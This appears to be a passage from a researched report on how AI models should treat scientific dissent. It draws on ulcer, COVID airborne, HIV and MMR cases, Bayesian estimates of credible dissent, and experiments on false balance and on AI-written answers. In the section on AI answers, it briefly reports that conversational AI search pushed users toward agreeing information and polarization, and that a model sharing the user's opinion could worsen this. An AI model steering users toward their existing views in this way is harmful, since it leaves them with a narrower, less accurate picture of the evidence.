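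A better test would also include questions on which doubt is reasonable. All three of Cheon's topics are settled, so a model that becomes more assertive when challenged does well on all of them. But if a user doubts that amyloid is the main cause of Alzheimer's, which experts do dispute, the same behaviour would lead the model to overstate the majority view. On both kinds of question, the test would check that a user's scepticism changes neither the model's account of the evidence nor its estimate of how many experts agree.

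## Whether credible dissent can be told from error in advance

An assistant can treat doubtful and trusting users alike and still mention the wrong dissenters. An assistant that reports only the expert consensus avoids this problem because it hardly mentions dissenters. The other three views would have an assistant divide space in proportion, lay out the dissent, or vary its answers. All three require someone to decide which dissent is worth showing before the dispute is settled.

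Four disputes that researchers have now settled show how hard it is to tell credible dissent from error in advance. The dissenters were right about stomach ulcers and the spread of COVID-19, and wrong about HIV and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. A fair comparison of these cases uses only what an outsider could have known at the time.

### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

*Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (Marshall and Warren, 1984) appeared in *The Lancet*. Barry Marshall worked in gastroenterology and Robin Warren in pathology at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia. They studied biopsies from 100 consecutive patients who had come for a stomach examination and found curved bacteria in 58 patients, including almost everyone who had an ulcer or active chronic inflammation of the stomach. They concluded only that the bacteria "may be an important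 factor" in these diseases.

The Biomedical Scientist's *Acute gastritis and Nobel Prize* quotes the reaction of Martin Blaser, who later became a leading researcher on the bacterium: "I thought, this guy is a madman." There was also a serious objection that the bacteria might have moved into stomachs that were already damaged. Marshall and Warren had no animal experiment showing that the bacteria could make a healthy stomach ill.

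Marshall answered in July 1984 by drinking a culture of the bacteria. He developed inflammation of the stomach, though not an ulcer. He and his colleagues gave a better answer in 1988 with a trial published in *The Lancet*. Ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria, compared with 21% of those who had got rid of them. In 1994, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended treating infected ulcer patients with antibiotics.

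Specialists in different fields reacted differently from the start. According to *Delayed gratification*, microbiologists who heard Marshall at a workshop in Brussels began looking for the bacteria themselves, while many gastroenterologists scoffed. An outsider could have seen that microbiologists thought the idea worth checking, but could not have known that Marshall was right.

### COVID-19 in the air

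On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) tweeted, "COVID-19 is NOT airborne." It held that the virus spread mainly through droplets that fall within about a metre and through contaminated hands and surfaces. Four days later, Lidia Morawska, an aerosol scientist in Brisbane, sent the WHO a petition from 36 experts on airborne infection. Their fields ranged from aerosol physics and virology to clinical medicine and ventilation.

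According to Morawska, Bahnfleth and colleagues in *Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Airborne Transmission*, the WHO replied that airborne spread was mainly limited to certain medical procedures, and two journals rejected the group's paper. One reviewer called the evidence "very weak" and pointed out that cases were falling in countries that had taken no measures against spread over several metres. But people who keep apart also breathe less of one another's air, so the fall in cases was compatible with both theories.

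*It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (Morawska and Milton, 2020) appeared in July with the support of 239 scientists. Morawska and Milton calculated that, in ordinary indoor air, a droplet five thousandths of a millimetre across would drift tens of metres before falling to the floor. They also cited video from a Chinese restaurant that showed no visible contact between an infected diner and the people at other tables who caught the virus. They admitted that the evidence for airborne spread was incomplete, but said the evidence for spread by large droplets and surfaces was too.

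A few weeks later, members of the WHO's advisory group published an article defending the droplet theory. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, found that the article's direct evidence consisted of infections within one family, one hospital case with negative air samples and one flight on which nobody caught the virus. The WHO also argued that the virus spread by droplets because most infections happened at close range. That doesn't follow, since the fine particles an infected person breathes out are also most concentrated close to that person.

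The WHO called airborne particles an important route of transmission on April 30, 2021, and the CDC did so a week later, according to *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022). All these accounts come from people who took the dissenters' side, but anyone can check the dates and official statements they cite, and both agencies did change their positions.

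It was hard to tell in 2020 who the relevant experts were. Most of the WHO's advisory group were hospital specialists in infectious disease, while many of the petitioners studied how particles move through air. An assistant that surveyed only the first group would have found a small minority who thought the virus spread through the air, but it might have found near agreement on this if it had surveyed only the second. The 239 signatures didn't show how common the view was among experts, because the organizers had invited people to sign if they agreed.

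### Duesberg on HIV

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had better credentials than Marshall. He was a leading expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences. In 1987 he argued in the journal *Cancer Research* that HIV was harmless. He pointed out that researchers could find the virus in only a tiny share of patients' immune cells, and that people fell ill years after infection, when their bodies had already made antibodies. He later blamed AIDS mainly on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first drug to treat HIV.

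Duesberg's questions about HIV were reasonable in 1987. Other scientists debated him in *Science* the following year, and then answered him with new findings. In 1993, researchers found that patients' lymph nodes held large amounts of the virus, which earlier blood tests had missed.

People with haemophilia provided a direct test, because doctors had treated them with clotting products from donated blood, and only some of these products contained HIV. In *Mortality before and after HIV infection in the complete UK population of haemophiliacs* (1995), Darby and colleagues reported that among British patients with severe haemophilia, the annual death rate stayed at 8 per 1,000 for the uninfected but reached 81 per 1,000 for the infected. Recreational drugs couldn't plausibly explain this difference between patients with the same disease, but Duesberg didn't change his mind.

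### Wakefield on the MMR vaccine

Like Marshall, Andrew Wakefield studied the gut, worked at a teaching hospital (the Royal Free in London) and published in *The Lancet*. In his 1998 paper on 12 children, he and his co-authors even wrote that they had not proved a link between the vaccine and the syndrome they described.

Wakefield's evidence was much weaker than Marshall and Warren's, and readers could see why at once. Marshall and Warren had examined 100 consecutive patients and could compare those with ulcers to those without. Wakefield's team described 12 children whom doctors had referred to the clinic, with no comparison group. The parents of eight linked their child's symptoms to the vaccine, but the timing could have been a coincidence. Robert Chen and Frank DeStefano of the CDC raised such problems in a commentary in the same issue.

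Wakefield suspected that measles virus from the vaccine persisted in the gut. In 2008, Hornig and colleagues tested bowel tissue from 25 children with autism and 13 without, all of whom had digestive problems, and found traces of the virus in one child from each group. Readers in 1998 did not know that Wakefield had received money through a lawyer who was preparing to sue vaccine makers. The journalist Brian Deer reported this in 2004, and most of Wakefield's co-authors then withdrew the paper's suggestion of a link, before the 2008 study.

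### How physicists recognize fringe work

Specialists often dismiss a paper before anyone has tested it. *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) lists the reasons gravitational-wave scientists gave for ignoring a paper that challenged the basis of their work. They disliked its style, had never heard of the author or the journal, and noticed that the journal's authors mostly cited one another. They also thought physicists had settled objections to relativity decades ago.

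Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by working in a field and can't fully explain it. An assistant can check who cites a journal, but it can't easily learn which arguments physicists gave up on after discussing them informally.

Collins and his co-authors, who are sociologists, wanted criteria that officials could use without understanding the physics. They interviewed fringe physicists and attended their conferences. Credentials were little help, since at least nine of the 23 speakers listed for one such conference had doctoral-level degrees in physics or a related subject. The sociologists looked instead at how people went about their work, and found six traits that set fringe groups apart from mainstream science:

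- They write for the public and not for other scientists, as astrologers do.
- They break basic norms of science, as researchers did when tobacco companies paid them to create doubt.
- They want to change what counts as evidence, as creationists do.
- They pursue a question that the field stopped discussing long ago.
- They exist mainly to oppose an accepted theory.
- They value individual brilliance so highly that they trust nobody else's results.

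The last trait was common at the conferences. Some speakers proposed that the Earth is expanding and others that electricity runs the universe, and they shared little except opposition to mainstream physics.

These traits identify the far fringe fairly well, but some would also have excluded good work. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) found that scientists had already abandoned the bacterial theory of ulcers before Palmer's 1954 study, which usually gets the blame. By 1984 the theory had been out of favour for more than thirty years. The idea of airborne infection had been rejected for even longer. Jimenez and colleagues trace the droplet theory to Charles Chapin, an American health official who argued in 1910 that diseases hardly ever spread through the air. Both groups of successful dissenters revived an idea that their field considered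 finished, but unlike the opponents of relativity, they had new evidence.

Style can mislead in both directions. *Automating the Horae* (2016) quotes a scientist's comments on a paper that arXiv, the archive where most physicists post their work, had moved to a different category. The scientist supported the paper's methods but said one diagram was the kind that "makes physicists think 'crackpot!'" The scientist explained that all physicists have such pictures in their heads but know to keep them private or explain them very precisely. A clumsy diagram shows that an author doesn't know the customs of the field, which is weak evidence that the author is wrong. Good style is now even weaker evidence that an author is right, since the AI model that Collins and colleagues loaded with ten fringe papers wrote like a competent reviewer.

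Collins and colleagues admit that their criteria are hardest to apply to what they call "marshy ground", where researchers disagree about whether a subject is respectable. Physicists once treated questions about the meaning of quantum theory this way, and journals wrongly dismissed work by David Bohm and others. Some of that work later proved valuable in quantum computing and cryptography. An assistant needs the most help with these disputes, since it can usually recognize the far fringe without a special test.

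### Five marks of credible dissent

People who want to identify credible dissent usually propose some combination of five marks: the dissenters have relevant expertise, publish where specialists will read them, make new predictions that others can test, answer objections, and have independent funding. The table shows how the four cases did on each.

| Mark | Marshall and Warren | Morawska's group | Duesberg | Wakefield |
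|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant expertise | Yes | Yes, but mostly outside infection control | Yes | In the gut, not in vaccine safety |
| Publication where specialists read | Yes | Yes, after two rejections | Yes | Yes |
| New testable predictions | Yes, and they held up | Yes, and they held up | Yes, and they failed | Yes, and they failed |
| Answers to objections | With new experiments | With new evidence | Kept the theory after it failed | Kept the theory after it failed |
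| Independent funding | No conflict apparent in 1984 | No conflicts reported | Yes | No, but nobody knew until 2004 |

Expertise and publication don't separate the right dissenters from the wrong ones. They are useful for excluding people who have never studied a subject, but they are little further help in judging a claim that has reached *The Lancet*. Publication can also come late. In April 2020, an assistant that waited for Morawska's group to publish in a leading medical journal would have missed the first three months of the dispute.

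Making testable predictions is also a poor sign that dissent is credible. Gordin (2017), a historian of science, points out that many fringe doctrines, including the denial that HIV causes AIDS, make very precise predictions. The predictions must also come true, and nobody can know whether they will when the work is published.

Funding is worth checking, but the check can miss errors. Duesberg's theory went against the interests of the companies that made HIV drugs, and Wakefield concealed his conflict of interest. The result also depends on how broadly one defines an interest. Some of Morawska's group worked in the ventilation industry's professional associations, and their fields stood to gain if governments took indoor air more seriously, but this was no reason to reject their physics.

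How dissenters answer objections separates these cases best. Marshall heard that the bacteria might be a result of illness and designed experiments to find out. Duesberg and Wakefield kept their theories after other researchers had tested them and found no support. Marshall took about four years to produce his trial, and the haemophilia study took eight to appear, so this evidence is scarcest early in a dispute, when an assistant most needs it.

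A careful reader could still have learned something early from the design of the studies. Marshall and Warren's study had a comparison group, which Wakefield's lacked. In 2020, a reader could have noticed that spread through close contact, which the WHO cited as evidence for droplet transmission, was also consistent with airborne transmission. An assistant that can read the papers should look for such points before it considers credentials, although four famous cases are far too few to show how reliable its judgments would be.

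### What medical reversals show

People remember Marshall because he was right, and have forgotten almost all the doctors who published new theories of ulcers that failed. In a collection of only the vindicated cases, every trait the dissenters shared, including being ridiculed, would look like a sign of genius. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), an essay on cold fusion, includes a proposal for research on protecting useful mavericks. Even the applicants concede that fringe proposals that were never vindicated far outnumber those that were.

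Studies of medical reversals are the closest thing to a systematic count. A reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less or than what doctors did before. *A decade of reversal* (Vinay Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading journal. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) confirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive.

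Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomized trials. They report this as 13%, but the share was 24% among the 1,644 trials that tested established practices. The other 1,373 tested new practices, so they could not have found a reversal. One reversal involved long compression stockings, which national guidelines had recommended to prevent blood clots after a stroke. Clots were about as common with the stockings as without them, and the stockings caused more side effects. In cancer research, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

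These figures are good evidence that guidelines can be wrong, but they don't mean that a dissenter has a 13% to 40% chance of being right. Researchers seldom pay for a large trial of something nobody doubts, and journals may prefer surprising results, so the tested practices were probably less well supported than average. Most also weren't matters of expert consensus. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if it was in a guideline or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials. Only 53% of their reversals had a systematic review agreeing that the practice didn't work.

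A reversal can also show that a treatment failed without showing that a rival theory is true. When a trial found that people with arthritis and torn knee cartilage did about as well with physical therapy as with surgery, the result vindicated doctors who had doubted the operation but didn't support any new theory of arthritis. To find out how often dissent proves right, researchers would have to list the dissenting claims from some past year, including the forgotten ones, and check what became of each.

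### What one mark is worth

Suppose that 2% of dissenting claims turn out to be right, and that some feature, such as answering objections with new data, appears in half of the right claims and a tenth of the wrong ones.

Out of 1,000 dissenting claims, 20 are right and 980 are wrong. Ten of the right ones have the mark, and so do 98 of the wrong ones. The chance that a claim with the mark is right is therefore

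10 / (10 + 98) ≈ 9%.

The mark raises the chance that a claim is right more than fourfold, but a marked claim is still about ten times as likely to be wrong as right. Ten of the 20 right claims lack the mark, so an assistant that ignored every unmarked claim would miss half of the right ones.

The 2% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of all dissenting claims that are right | Chance with the mark | Chance without it |
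|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 36% | 6% |

The lowest row might suit letters from strangers with a theory of everything, and the highest might suit journal objections by specialists in a field that is already divided. An assistant should therefore first identify the kind of dissent, because applying the same rate to both would overstate the credibility of the letters and understate that of the specialists' objections.

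A second mark helps only if it adds information. If it were also five times as common among right claims as among wrong ones, and independent of the first, the chance that the claim is right would rise from 9% to about 34%. But marks tend to occur together, because an expert is more likely both to get into a specialist journal and to know which objections need an answer. If, among claims that have the first mark, the second is only one and a half times as common in right claims as in wrong ones, the chance rises only to 13%.

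A 9% chance of being right can justify a mention. If an assistant gives one sentence to each of the 108 marked claims, its users will hear of ten that turn out to be right and read only 98 sentences about the rest. Giving each claim as much space as the majority view would mean far more reading, and it would make a ten-to-one dispute look like an even one. In 1984, an assistant could accurately have said, "A few specialists argue that bacteria cause ulcers, and others have begun testing this," and a doctor who read that could have looked up the paper.

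### How the stakes change the threshold

Whether a 9% chance is worth acting on depends on what each mistake would cost, the same consideration of inductive risk that applies to drug safety. Let *p* be the chance that the dissenters are right, *B* the benefit of following their advice if they are, and *C* the cost of following it if they aren't. Following it makes sense when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or

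*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Someone in April 2020 might have wondered whether to open the windows at a family gathering. If the benefit of fresh air in an airborne outbreak was 50 times the discomfort of a cold room, opening them made sense as long as the dissenters' chance of being right was above 1/51, or about 2%. Even a 9% chance was therefore enough. Morawska and Milton reasoned similarly when they argued that better ventilation was often cheap and would help even if people did it only partly.

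The same chance that the theory was right didn't justify every precaution it implied. High-grade masks were scarce, and each one a shopper wore was one fewer for a nurse. If the benefit was only four times the harm, the theory needed a 20% chance of being right to justify wearing one. These ratios are invented, but they show why an assistant should connect a dissenting view to a particular decision. It could have told users that the WHO and a group of aerosol scientists disagreed, and that opening a window was worthwhile whoever was right.

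For HIV and MMR, by contrast, acting on the dissenting view could do serious harm if it was wrong. A patient who followed Duesberg's advice would stop taking HIV medicine, and could die if Duesberg was wrong. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, invited Duesberg onto an advisory panel in 2000, and the government delayed providing HIV drugs. In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (2008), Chigwedere and colleagues estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths. In England, the share of children who had the MMR vaccine by age two fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, leaving more of them exposed to measles.

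High stakes can also be a reason to hear a warning with little evidence behind it. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* describes people with unconventional views about catastrophic risks as "doubly unwelcome", because the subject is already highly charged. But every alarming claim has high stakes if it is true, so an assistant that looked only at *B* would have to relay all of them. It also needs some reason to think *p* isn't close to zero, and it must take into account the harm the recommended precaution could do.

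Large studies have now found no link between vaccines and autism, and acting on the claim that there is one would put children at risk.

By the same reasoning, the theory that infections contribute to Alzheimer's disease deserves a mention. Its supporters include specialists, they publish in leading journals, and the Welsh study of the shingles vaccine fits one of their predictions. Another prediction failed when a trial reported in 2025 found that the antiviral drug valacyclovir didn't slow early Alzheimer's in people who carried a herpes virus. An assistant should include both results. It could tell a researcher that the theory is worth testing further, and a patient that no one has shown that antivirals help.

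## What readers take from an answer that mentions dissent

If an assistant says that some specialists think infections cause Alzheimer's disease, a user may conclude that a few researchers are testing an interesting idea, or that scientists don't know what they are talking about. If almost any mention of dissent leads readers to the second conclusion, an assistant should state the consensus and leave the dissent out. But if good wording can prevent that misunderstanding, the assistant can give each view proportionate space.

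Most of the evidence comes from experiments with news articles and television debates. Researchers have done much less with AI answers.

### Both sides in the newspaper

Concern about false balance grew out of climate coverage. Boykoff and Boykoff counted how often four American newspapers gave both sides equal attention. They found that in 1988 and 1989 most articles stressed the human contribution to warming, as scientists did. Equal treatment became common in 1990, after a small group of sceptics began to appear in the news and politicians took up their arguments. Over the whole period, 78% of the 367 articles that discussed what to do about warming were balanced. Balance on that question is easier to defend than balance on the cause of warming, since policy depends partly on values.

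By 2005 and 2006, coverage in the same papers no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus, according to Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?*, which describes Max Boykoff's later research.

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) gave each of 327 people one of four articles. One presented only claims that vaccines cause autism, one presented only claims that they don't, one presented both, and one was about something else. People who read both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided.

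Readers who see one claim on each side in an article, and know nothing else about the dispute, have little reason to suspect that nearly all the experts agree with one side. An assistant could tell them when this is the case.

### When readers can see how the experts divide

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether telling readers how experts are divided is enough to give them an accurate sense of the consensus. In one experiment, 393 Americans each read a statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed with it. Of the panel, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. The economists were more divided on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers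 to find jobs, with 38% agreeing, 27% uncertain and 36% disagreeing. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

The comments made people see less agreement on questions where nearly all of the panel agreed, but made little difference where the panel was already split. People who read the comments were also less inclined to say that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

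One of Koehler's questions has an answer that participants could have worked out from the table. If we pick two economists at random, the chance that they share an opinion on the carbon tax is

0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² ≈ 87%,

while on the minimum wage it is about 35%. People who had read the opposing comments distinguished less sharply between such cases, with the figures still in front of them. But on a more concrete question, how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, the comments had no statistically clear effect. They may have changed people's sense of how much economists quarrel more than their idea of how many are on each side.

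Koehler also ran three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked, disliked or been lukewarm about a film, then estimated its average score out of 100. Also reading extracts from the most glowing and most hostile reviews narrowed the gap between estimates for acclaimed and mediocre films, but only by about 0.4, 1 and 5 points in the three experiments. The gap narrowed most when participants had to rate each extract before judging the film, which made them pay attention to it.

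These effects are small, and the conditions were fairly favorable to the dissenter. Each side got one comment of similar length, and nobody explained why the lone dissenter had failed to persuade the other 93%. Koehler's results show that a headcount doesn't fully cancel the effect of a quotation, but they leave open what happens when the dissent gets less space and a reply.

### Outnumbering, warning and replying

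Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, came closer to testing that. They invented a disease, dysomeria, so that nobody would have an opinion about its vaccine, and showed mock television debates to 887 people in three experiments. In every debate, a guest questioned the vaccine's safety and the honesty of health authorities. The researchers measured how much this lowered viewers' opinion of the vaccine and their willingness to get it.

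In some versions three supporters of vaccination faced three opponents, and in others five supporters faced one opponent. The researchers found no evidence that outnumbering the opponents reduced the damage, even in the experiment where all the guests spoke. Replying to the opponent's claims and showing the audience a short warning before the debate both reduced it. The warning explained how giving two sides equal time can mislead an audience, and it worked whether or not anyone replied to the opponent.

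More voices on the majority's side didn't help by themselves, which is awkward for the rule of due weight. An assistant that follows the rule by writing 160 words for one theory and ten for another may do less good than one that uses 20 of those words to explain what is wrong with the minority theory. The participants were mostly students, though, and five guests in a debate may not affect people the same way as four-fifths of a written answer.

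In three experiments on climate change, reported in *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2021), Imundo and Rapp found that reading a contrarian's view lowered people's estimate of how far experts agree. This happened even when a climate scientist's view appeared beside it, and whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. But people who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence showed no such drop, and some of their estimates and beliefs moved closer to the scientific view. In Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), the researchers suggest that journalists who think it important to include fringe voices can use such a statement to avoid making a consensus look like a controversy.

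The statement probably repaired the damage here, when Koehler's table of percentages didn't, because the comparisons differ. Everyone in Koehler's experiments saw the percentages, so he measured how much the dissent lowered perceived agreement among readers who already had them. Suppose people at first guess that 70% of experts agree. A statement of the true figure raises their guess to 90%, and a quotation from a dissenter lowers it by five points. Their final guess of 85% is more accurate than their first, but less accurate than if they had seen only the statement. These numbers are invented, but they fit both sets of results.

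On this reading, mentioning dissent has a downside even when it is worded well. The infection theory of Alzheimer's is still worth mentioning, because it may be right and a user could learn something from it. Mentioning a claim that large studies have already tested and rejected is hard to justify unless the user has asked about it.

Readers may also accept what an assistant says about expert opinion without changing their own views. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* reanalyses an influential experiment on telling people about the climate consensus. It mentions several other experiments in which such messages failed to change beliefs or support for policies. In one, the messages backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. An assistant that reports expert opinion accurately has done part of its job even if the user remains unconvinced, but it shouldn't count on the percentage of experts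 who agree to persuade anyone.

### Two versions of the CDC page

When the CDC rewrote its autism page, researchers got an unusual chance to test real official wording. Robert Böhm, Alina Schneider, Cornelia Betsch and Lau Lilleholt published their results in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (*Science*, April 2026). They divided 2,989 American adults into three groups. One read the CDC's old statement that vaccines and autism are not linked, another read its new statement, and the third read neither. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, participants then rated their agreement with statements about vaccines, science and government on a seven-point scale.

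LISAvienna's *Communication from the US health authority CDC fuels scepticism about vaccines* reports that people who read the new text thought side effects were more likely, worried more about safety and were less willing to get vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less and were more ready to accept habits of thought typical of science denial, such as quoting studies selectively or demanding impossible proof. The old text tended to reduce uncertainty and raise willingness to get vaccinated. Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026) reports that the results didn't depend on people's politics.

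The Vienna announcement gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and the researchers measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, not whether they did. They argue that even a modest decline would matter if it lasted and spread across the population.

Many people who read an answer that mentions dissent have no firm view for it to overturn. KFF, a health research organization, reports in *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) that 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, but fewer than 5% called it definitely true. Most chose "probably true" or "probably false". KFF (2026) found the same pattern in a later poll on several vaccine myths. Readers this unsure could come to either accept or reject such claims. An assistant also gains less by leaving out the autism claim, since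 most of its users will have heard it elsewhere.

Defenders of the consensus view can fairly cite the experiment, but it doesn't show that every mention of doubt does harm. The new CDC text went much further, withdrawing the conclusion that vaccines don't cause autism and accusing health authorities of ignoring studies. Participants read the whole message, so we can't tell whether the doubt or the accusation did more to change their minds. A test closer to an assistant's answer would show participants a plain "no", followed by a sentence saying that the CDC now disagrees and why experts reject its reasons.

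In *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026), the researchers say their study isn't an argument against openness, and that any statement of uncertainty should be in proportion to the evidence. Böhm would also include a clear recommendation about what to do.

### What leaving doubt out can cost

One reason for admitting doubt is that people may trust a source less if it hides what it doesn't know. Admitting doubt can also reduce trust, but the effect appears to be small. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in all. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the text said that the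 number might be higher or lower instead of giving a numerical range.

Disagreement among experts may be harder to report than other kinds of uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, compared four kinds: gaps in knowledge, margins of error, the provisional nature of all science, and a lack of consensus. Their 2,247 participants read about climate change, labels on genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery. Stating uncertainty usually made no significant difference to people's beliefs, their intentions or how credible they found the text, but saying that experts disagreed occasionally had a small negative effect.

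Carefully acknowledging dissent probably makes readers trust an assistant a little less now, but leaving it out could reduce their trust more later if the dissenters turn out to be right. People remember claims like the WHO's flat statement that COVID-19 was not airborne.

The best evidence on this is indirect. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes a preparatory study in which 114 people saw real statements that scientists had made during the pandemic. One group saw statements that had turned out mostly correct, and the other saw mostly wrong statements by the same scientists. Trust in science was 0.74 standard deviations higher in the first group. If trust follows a bell curve, an average member of that group trusted science more than about 77% of the second group did. Belief in scientists' integrity differed almost as much as overall trust, even though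 being wrong does not make a scientist dishonest.

When the researchers used these statements in their main experiment, with unvaccinated German adults in 2021, they found no evidence that the change in trust altered people's intentions to protect themselves. The experiment also didn't test whether mentioning dissent protects trust in a source, because none of the wrong statements mentioned any. To test that, researchers would need to show some people a confident error and others the same error with "some specialists disagree" attached, then reveal that the dissenting specialists were right. The second group would probably be more forgiving, but that is a guess.

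### Experiments with AI answers

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 4,927 American adults saw answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, including whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Some participants learned that AI had written the text, and others saw the same text as ordinary search results. Participants trusted the text less when they thought it came from AI.

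Adding references and links raised readers' trust again, and it made no difference whether the links worked or led to nonexistent sources. The effect was larger among people with less education. A link to a dissenter's paper may therefore make a dissenting claim look better supported even to readers who don't open it, and click data show that hardly anyone will. People who trusted the AI answers more clicked more, but they spent less time evaluating what they read.

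Li and Aral also coloured text to show the system's confidence, with orange for low and green for high. Both colours lowered trust. If a company flagged minority views with a coloured label, readers might trust the whole answer less, including the part that nearly all experts accept.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Chenglei Si, Navita Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to judge factual claims. Those who read a model's explanation of why a claim was true or false worked faster than those who used search results and were about as accurate, but they tended to believe the model when it was wrong. When the model instead explained both why the claim might be true and why it might be false, people relied on it less blindly but still did no better overall than those using search results.

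Seeing both sides protected people from a model's mistakes but didn't make them better judges, so the result is mixed for the view that users should weigh the arguments themselves. The claims also had right answers that a person could look up, unlike the question of what mainly causes Alzheimer's, and models have improved greatly since then.

Using an assistant can also change what people go on to read. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which people had to find the best of several options using either Google or ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites but chose just as well. This is reassuring when one option is clearly best, but less so for a disputed question, where the pages they skipped might have held the only good statement of a minority view.

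Talking with an AI may narrow what people look for on political questions. *ConSearcher* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who asked people to prepare essays on topics such as whether the US government should fund cities that limit their cooperation with immigration officials. Conversational AI search made people more likely to seek out information that agreed with them and made their opinions more polarized. A model that shared the user's opinion could make this worse. If the same happens with medicine, an assistant has another reason to mention the main alternatives without being asked.

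Conversation can also help an assistant explain why a claim is wrong. In *Just the Facts* (2026), discussing a conspiracy theory with an AI lowered belief in it by about 13 points compared with a control group. The assistant argued against the theory, as in the earlier experiments by Costello and colleagues, so the study supports giving reasons but didn't test answers that present dissent fairly.

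There is the least evidence on how mentioning a credible minority in a single AI answer affects what people conclude from it, which is the question that matters most for the four views. Audits can't fill this gap. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), for example, compares five search systems on 11,000 real queries but doesn't measure what users perceived or did.

### Wording the dissent

Taken together, the experiments favour an answer that gives the main conclusion first, says how large the minority is, explains why most experts disagree with it, and links to the best statement of its case. For someone who asks what causes Alzheimer's, the part about infections might read:

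"Most researchers think a protein called amyloid plays an important early role in Alzheimer's. A small minority think infections help set off the disease. They point to a Welsh study in which a shingles vaccine lowered the risk of dementia by about a fifth. Others reply that the study covered every kind of dementia, and that an antiviral drug failed to slow early Alzheimer's in a 2025 trial. The minority set out their case here."

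The support for each part of this wording varies a good deal:

| Part of the answer | Evidence from news and debates | Evidence from AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Main conclusion first | Weak: order changed only one of Koehler's measures | Little or none |
| Size of the minority | Fairly good: it helps, but doesn't fully offset a quoted dissenter | Little or none |
| Why most experts disagree | Good: replies reduced the harm in mock debates | Good for conspiracy theories, untested for credible dissent |
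| Link to the best statement of the dissent | Little or none | Links raise trust, but nobody has shown that they improve understanding |

The case for putting the conclusion first rests mostly on common sense. Koehler's participants were more willing to base policy on the experts' view when the agreeing economist's comment came first (an average of 3.25 out of 5, compared with 2.87). But the order of the comments didn't change how much agreement participants perceived, and neither did putting the table of percentages before or after the comments. Imundo and Rapp's statement worked even though it came last.

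An assistant should give the size of the minority as a number if a good survey exists. Koehler cites an earlier experiment in which calling an expert "one of the few who disagrees" didn't entirely remove the effect of false balance. Rode et al. (2021) describe research in which a plain sentence or a pie chart conveyed the climate consensus better than metaphors did, and another study in which a picture of ten scientists, nine green and one red, had only a weak effect. A plain phrase such as "about nine in ten specialists" is probably as good as anything more elaborate.

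An answer should avoid repeating a false claim to correct it. The Australian National University's *‘Fuel to the fire’* describes an experiment in which climate sceptics' claims seemed truer to people the second time they saw them. More than 90% of the participants accepted climate science, and the effect appeared even among those most worried about climate change. An answer about a false vaccine claim can say "no" and describe the large studies without restating the claim in every paragraph.

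When an answer must describe two unequal sides at length, an assistant could use the warning from the dysomeria debates: "Describing both views may make this look more evenly divided than it is." The warning is easy to add and worked well with students, but people would soon learn to skip it if it appeared in every answer.

A direct test of the whole format would be easy to run. Researchers could give people one of four answers to the same question: the consensus alone, the consensus with a bare mention of dissent, the same with the size of the minority, and the same again with the reasons most experts disagree. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, they would need roughly

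*n* = 16 / *d*²

readers of each. For a small effect of 0.2 that is 400 per version, or 1,600 for each question, so one study of vaccines and amyloid would need about as many people as the CDC experiment did.

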